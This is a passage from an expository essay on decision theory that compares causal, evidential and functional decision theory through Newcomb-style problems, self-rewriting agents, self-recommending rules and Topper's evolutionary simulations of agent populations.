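| Bet on the Red Sox | +$2 | −$1 |

An EDT agent prefers the Red Sox whichever announcement it hears, because the Red Sox row is better in both columns. It should expect to win once and lose nine times, for a total loss of $7. A CDT agent ignores the announcement, since its bet doesn't influence the game, and bets on the Yankees. It should expect to gain $7 in total.

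So neither side always ends up richer. *Richness and rationality* (2018) concludes that the argument from riches leads to deadlock.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that in some problems an agent does badly only because the problem rewards irrationality. If a mind reader gives $1,000,000 to everyone who follows EDT, other people's failure to get the money isn't evidence against their theories. But Newcomb's predictor rewards anyone she expects to take one box, however they arrive at that choice. Yudkowsky and Soares add that FDT's defenders think one-boxing is rational, so dismissing one-boxers' winnings as a reward for irrationality begs the question.

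Yudkowsky and Soares admit that it is hard to define which problems are fair. Suppose someone keeps a copy of Fiona, their FDT agent, and fines anyone who makes the same choice as the copy. The fine depends only on what people choose, yet Fiona always pays it and a CDT agent might not. They think the game is unfair to Fiona, but they have no general method for turning it into an equivalent game that is unfair to a different agent.

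### Rewriting oneself on Monday

Suppose a CDT agent will face Newcomb's problem on Friday, and on Monday it can permanently rewrite its decision procedure so that it will take one box. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, examines the agent and then either fills the closed box or leaves it empty. She may do this on Tuesday, or she may have already done it on Sunday. For the Sunday case, let p be the agent's credence on Monday that she filled the box.

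| | Predictor examines the agent on Tuesday | Predictor examined the agent on Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite itself to take one box | $990,000 | $1,000,000p |
| Leave itself alone | $11,000 | $1,000,000p + $1,000 |

If the predictor is coming on Tuesday, the agent should pay up to $979,000 for the rewrite, because it will cause the predictor to expect one-boxing. If the predictor came on Sunday, the agent should refuse the rewrite even if it is free. The rewrite can't affect what the predictor has already put in the box, and would only make the agent leave $1,000 behind.

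Yudkowsky and Soares, citing Burgess, use a similar pair of offers. A CDT agent would eagerly accept an offer to bind itself to one-boxing before the predictor makes her forecast. In the smoking lesion problem, it would reject an offer to bind itself not to smoke, because the commitment would not make cancer less likely.

If the agent can write any procedure on Monday, it should write one that takes one box when the predictor examined the new procedure, and both boxes when she examined only the old one. People who discuss decision theory on online forums call this agent "Son-of-CDT". It no longer follows CDT, because if she came on Tuesday, it leaves $1,000 behind on Friday even though it can no longer affect her forecast. It doesn't follow FDT either, since it takes both boxes if she came on Sunday. It averages $990,000 with a Tuesday predictor and $11,000 with a Sunday one.

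The agent must not be able to undo the rewrite. If it still reasoned using CDT on Friday morning, it would change itself back to collect the extra $1,000. A predictor who foresaw this on Tuesday would leave the box empty.

An agent that rewrites its own code can influence a predictor's forecast only if it does so before she gets the information she uses. If she makes her forecast on Tuesday from a copy of the code taken on Sunday, a rewrite on Monday can't influence it. Meacham imagines a predictor who makes her forecast before the agent is born, so no commitment the agent makes could come early enough.

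The same thing happens in the twins' game. Suppose a technician will copy the agent on Tuesday, and neither the agent nor the copy will be able to tell which is the original. On Monday, the agent should rewrite itself to cooperate with its copies, because this will cause the copy to cooperate and the agent will get 2 instead of 1. But if the technician made the copy on Sunday, there are two agents on Monday that can rewrite themselves, and each sees that its rewrite won't affect the other. Both therefore write procedures that defect against the other, and each gets 1, although they are just as similar as the pair from Tuesday.

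Critics of CDT find this dependence on the date senseless, because the prizes and the predictor's accuracy are the same in both cases. A causal decision theorist can reply that a vaccination on Monday may protect someone from an infection on Tuesday but can't prevent one she caught on Sunday. This explains well why a CDT agent would turn itself into Son-of-CDT, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks a correlation with Sunday's forecast should count even without causal influence, since that was the original disagreement.

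To decide whether to pay for the rewrite, the agent has to predict what it will do on Friday if it declines, so a false belief about its own theory can cost it money. Omar, who calculates as CDT directs but thinks he follows EDT, expects to take one box on Friday anyway. If someone offers him the rewrite for $100 before the predictor makes its prediction on Tuesday, he sees no benefit and declines. The predictor examines him, correctly forecasts that he will take both boxes, and leaves the closed box empty. On Friday he calculates as usual, takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

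His mistake can also cost him money if the predictor came on Sunday. He is already a two-boxer, but he wrongly expects to leave $1,000 behind on Friday, so on Monday he would pay up to $1,000 to be rewritten as a two-boxer.

Omar's belief about his theory therefore affects what he does on Monday, although it made no difference when he stood in front of the boxes. Like the reformed Professor Procrastinate, he uses this belief to predict what he will do later. If he learned that he follows CDT, he would change the number in the bottom row of the table and compare the rows as before.

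### Should a theory recommend itself?

Yudkowsky and Soares consider it an advantage of FDT that, as far as they know, an FDT agent facing fair problems never wants to follow a different theory. Even after receiving a blackmailer's letter, it wouldn't want to switch to CDT just long enough to pay. It reasons that if its decision procedure made such switches, blackmailers would have threatened it more often. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that FDT agents don't need to bind themselves in advance, because they already act as they would have bound themselves to act.

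Topper works through a case, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a driver offers a lift to an agent stranded in the desert in return for a promise to pay $1,000 when they reach town. The driver has a 70% chance of correctly judging whether the agent will pay, and leaves it behind if he thinks it won't. Being left behind is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once in town, a CDT agent has no reason to pay, so its expected loss is 0.7 × $1,000,000 = $700,000. An agent that would pay has an expected loss of 0.3 × $1,000,000 + 0.7 × $1,000 = $300,700. While still in the desert, the CDT agent should therefore be willing to pay up to $399,300 to make itself unable to break its promise. An FDT agent would pay in town anyway, so it doesn't need to bind itself in this way. Topper finds it worrying that CDT agents should have to pay to have fewer options.

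Brian Skyrms had asked when a decision rule recommends itself. Meacham makes the question precise using complete strategies. A complete strategy assigns an act to every decision problem an agent might face. A rule is self-recommending if the strategy its followers carry out is among the best strategies by the rule's own standard.

A decision theory's failure to recommend itself is sometimes harmless. A woman who expects to forget that a coin landed heads might do better to bet on heads regardless than to follow any sensible theory using the worse information she will have later. Someone whose values are about to change may not want her future self to pursue the new ones effectively. An alcoholic might judge that the best strategy is to go to the bar and not drink, but stay at home because she doubts she would stick to it. Meacham sets such cases aside and finds that EDT and CDT still don't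 always recommend themselves.

EDT fails when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. Before seeing them, an EDT agent would rate a strategy of taking only the full box far above its own strategy of taking both.

For CDT, Meacham uses a puzzle by Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the last, and offers them all to Eve over two minutes, at ever shorter intervals. The first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the second 1/4, and so on. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. No single piece can change whether she accepts finitely or infinitely many, so CDT tells her to accept each one. She ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. Stopping after 100 pieces would give her almost 1, which is almost 10 better by CDT's own standard. Nobody in the story predicts Eve's choices or rewards her for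 being irrational.

A second case is more worrying because its problem can't be blamed on infinity. A man who has met Death is in the desert, an hour's walk from both Damascus and Aleppo. If he isn't in a city by nightfall, five hours from now, jackals will eat him, which is worse than meeting Death. As he walks towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death is waiting there, so he turns back towards the other. Meacham argues that if the man follows CDT, he will wander thirsty for four hours and then go to whichever city is closer. The man can foresee this at the start and would be better off picking a city and walking to it.

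Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame Eve's bad outcome on her inability to bind herself. If she could commit to a finite number of pieces, CDT would tell her to. Meacham replies that giving her this ability changes the problem, because it adds options she didn't have. We also want advice for people who can't bind themselves, a group that includes most of us most of the time.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit calls a theory *self-effacing* if it tells people to make themselves believe some other theory, and he denies that this shows that the first theory is false. He imagines a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, and tells the robber that he loves his children, so please go ahead and kill them. The robber can see that threats are now useless. Parfit thinks it was rational for the man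 to take the drug, but that what he does under its influence is still irrational.

The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed, holding that if acquiring a disposition is rational, acting on it can be too. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* sides with Parfit and gives a simpler example, in which a demon scans people's brains and tortures anyone who is more than minimally rational. People would be better off reasoning badly enough to escape torture, but their reasoning would still be bad.

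Causal decision theorists can say the same about Newcomb's problem. According to Burgess, an agent should commit itself to one box while it can still influence the forecast, and take both boxes afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that someone who two-boxes may have failed to prepare rationally. Taking both boxes is still rational given the situation she is now in.

If Parfit's robber could recognise an FDT agent, the agent could refuse his demand without taking a drug. The dispute over whether refusing would be rational is the same as in the blackmail case.

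A bad theory can also recommend itself. If Ruth, who settles everything by the alphabet, must choose among alphabetical, causal, evidential and functional decision theory, she will choose the alphabetical one. So self-recommendation can't establish that a theory is correct. A theory's failure to recommend itself counts against it more in some cases than in others. CDT's defenders can blame the demon for punishing good reasoning, but the man wandering between Damascus and Aleppo loses his four hours by repeatedly following CDT's advice.

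### Evolving decision theorists

Topper hoped to settle some of these disputes by experiment. He simulated populations of agents that played games over many generations. In each generation, 1% of the agents reproduced, with higher earners more likely to do so, and 1% died, with lower earners more likely to die. Another 0.1% switched to a random type.

In the first game, a prisoner's dilemma, 10,000 agents began as equal numbers of FDT agents, unconditional cooperators and defectors, who stood in for CDT agents. Mutual cooperation paid 7 each and mutual defection 4. If only one player cooperated, the defector got 10 and the cooperator 1. Before choosing, each agent received a signal of its partner's type that was right 90% of the time. The FDT agents calculated that they should cooperate only when the signal said that their partner was also an FDT agent. Topper's figures give these average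 payoffs in the first generation:

| | Against a defector | Against a cooperator | Against an FDT agent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDT agent | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.70 | 6.8 |
| Defector | 4.00 | 10.00 | 4.30 | 6.1 |
| Cooperator | 1.00 | 7.00 | 1.30 | 3.1 |

FDT agents did slightly worse than defectors against the first two types, because they sometimes misread a signal and cooperated when they shouldn't have. They made up for this when they met each other, and they came to dominate the population, even when defectors greatly outnumbered them at the start, as long as mutations kept occurring. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, they always defected and had no advantage.

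The second game was Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, prizes of $10,000 and $1,000, and a predictor that was right 99% of the time. If an FDT agent found the larger prize missing, it took the $1,000, so it averaged 0.99 × $10,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $9,910. A CDT agent averaged 0.01 × $11,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $1,100. FDT agents spread so quickly that the population after 200 generations was the same even when it started with only CDT agents.

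In the third game, each agent tried to guess two-thirds of the average guess, between 0 and 100. A third of the agents guessed at random, averaging about 50. In the first round, the CDT agents guessed 23.68 and the FDT agents guessed 21.05, exactly two-thirds of the average. FDT agents eventually made up about 78% of the population and CDT agents 22%.

But the CDT agents guessed badly because Topper had programmed them to leave other CDT agents out of their estimates. He concedes that this model is rather shallow. CDT lets an agent predict what others like it will guess, as long as it doesn't think its own guess influences theirs. If the CDT agents had included each other, both types would have correctly guessed 20. Here, knowing that it follows CDT could help an agent predict other CDT agents.

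The result for Newcomb's problem is sound, but a causal decision theorist could have predicted it. Topper's predictor examines agents after they have inherited their procedures, so inheriting a disposition to take one box causes an agent to find more money. A CDT agent that could choose its descendants' procedures would make them one-boxers, for the same reason that it would rewrite itself on Monday if the prediction were going to be made on Tuesday.

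Which theory spreads also depends on the environment. If the predictor instead paid agents for following EDT, EDT would spread. The prisoner's dilemma result holds only if the signal is reliable enough. In Wei Dai's mixed population, where agents couldn't tell their partners' types, the CDT agents earned more.

Topper's simulation supports the claim that being willing to leave the $1,000 makes an agent richer on average, but two-boxers like Rachel already accept that. Topper compares the theories himself, by adding up what their followers earn. The agents don't have to make this comparison or have any beliefs about decision theory. A machine wired to cooperate whenever the signal read "FDT", and to defect otherwise, would have earned the same 6.8 if other agents' signals had identified it as an FDT agent.
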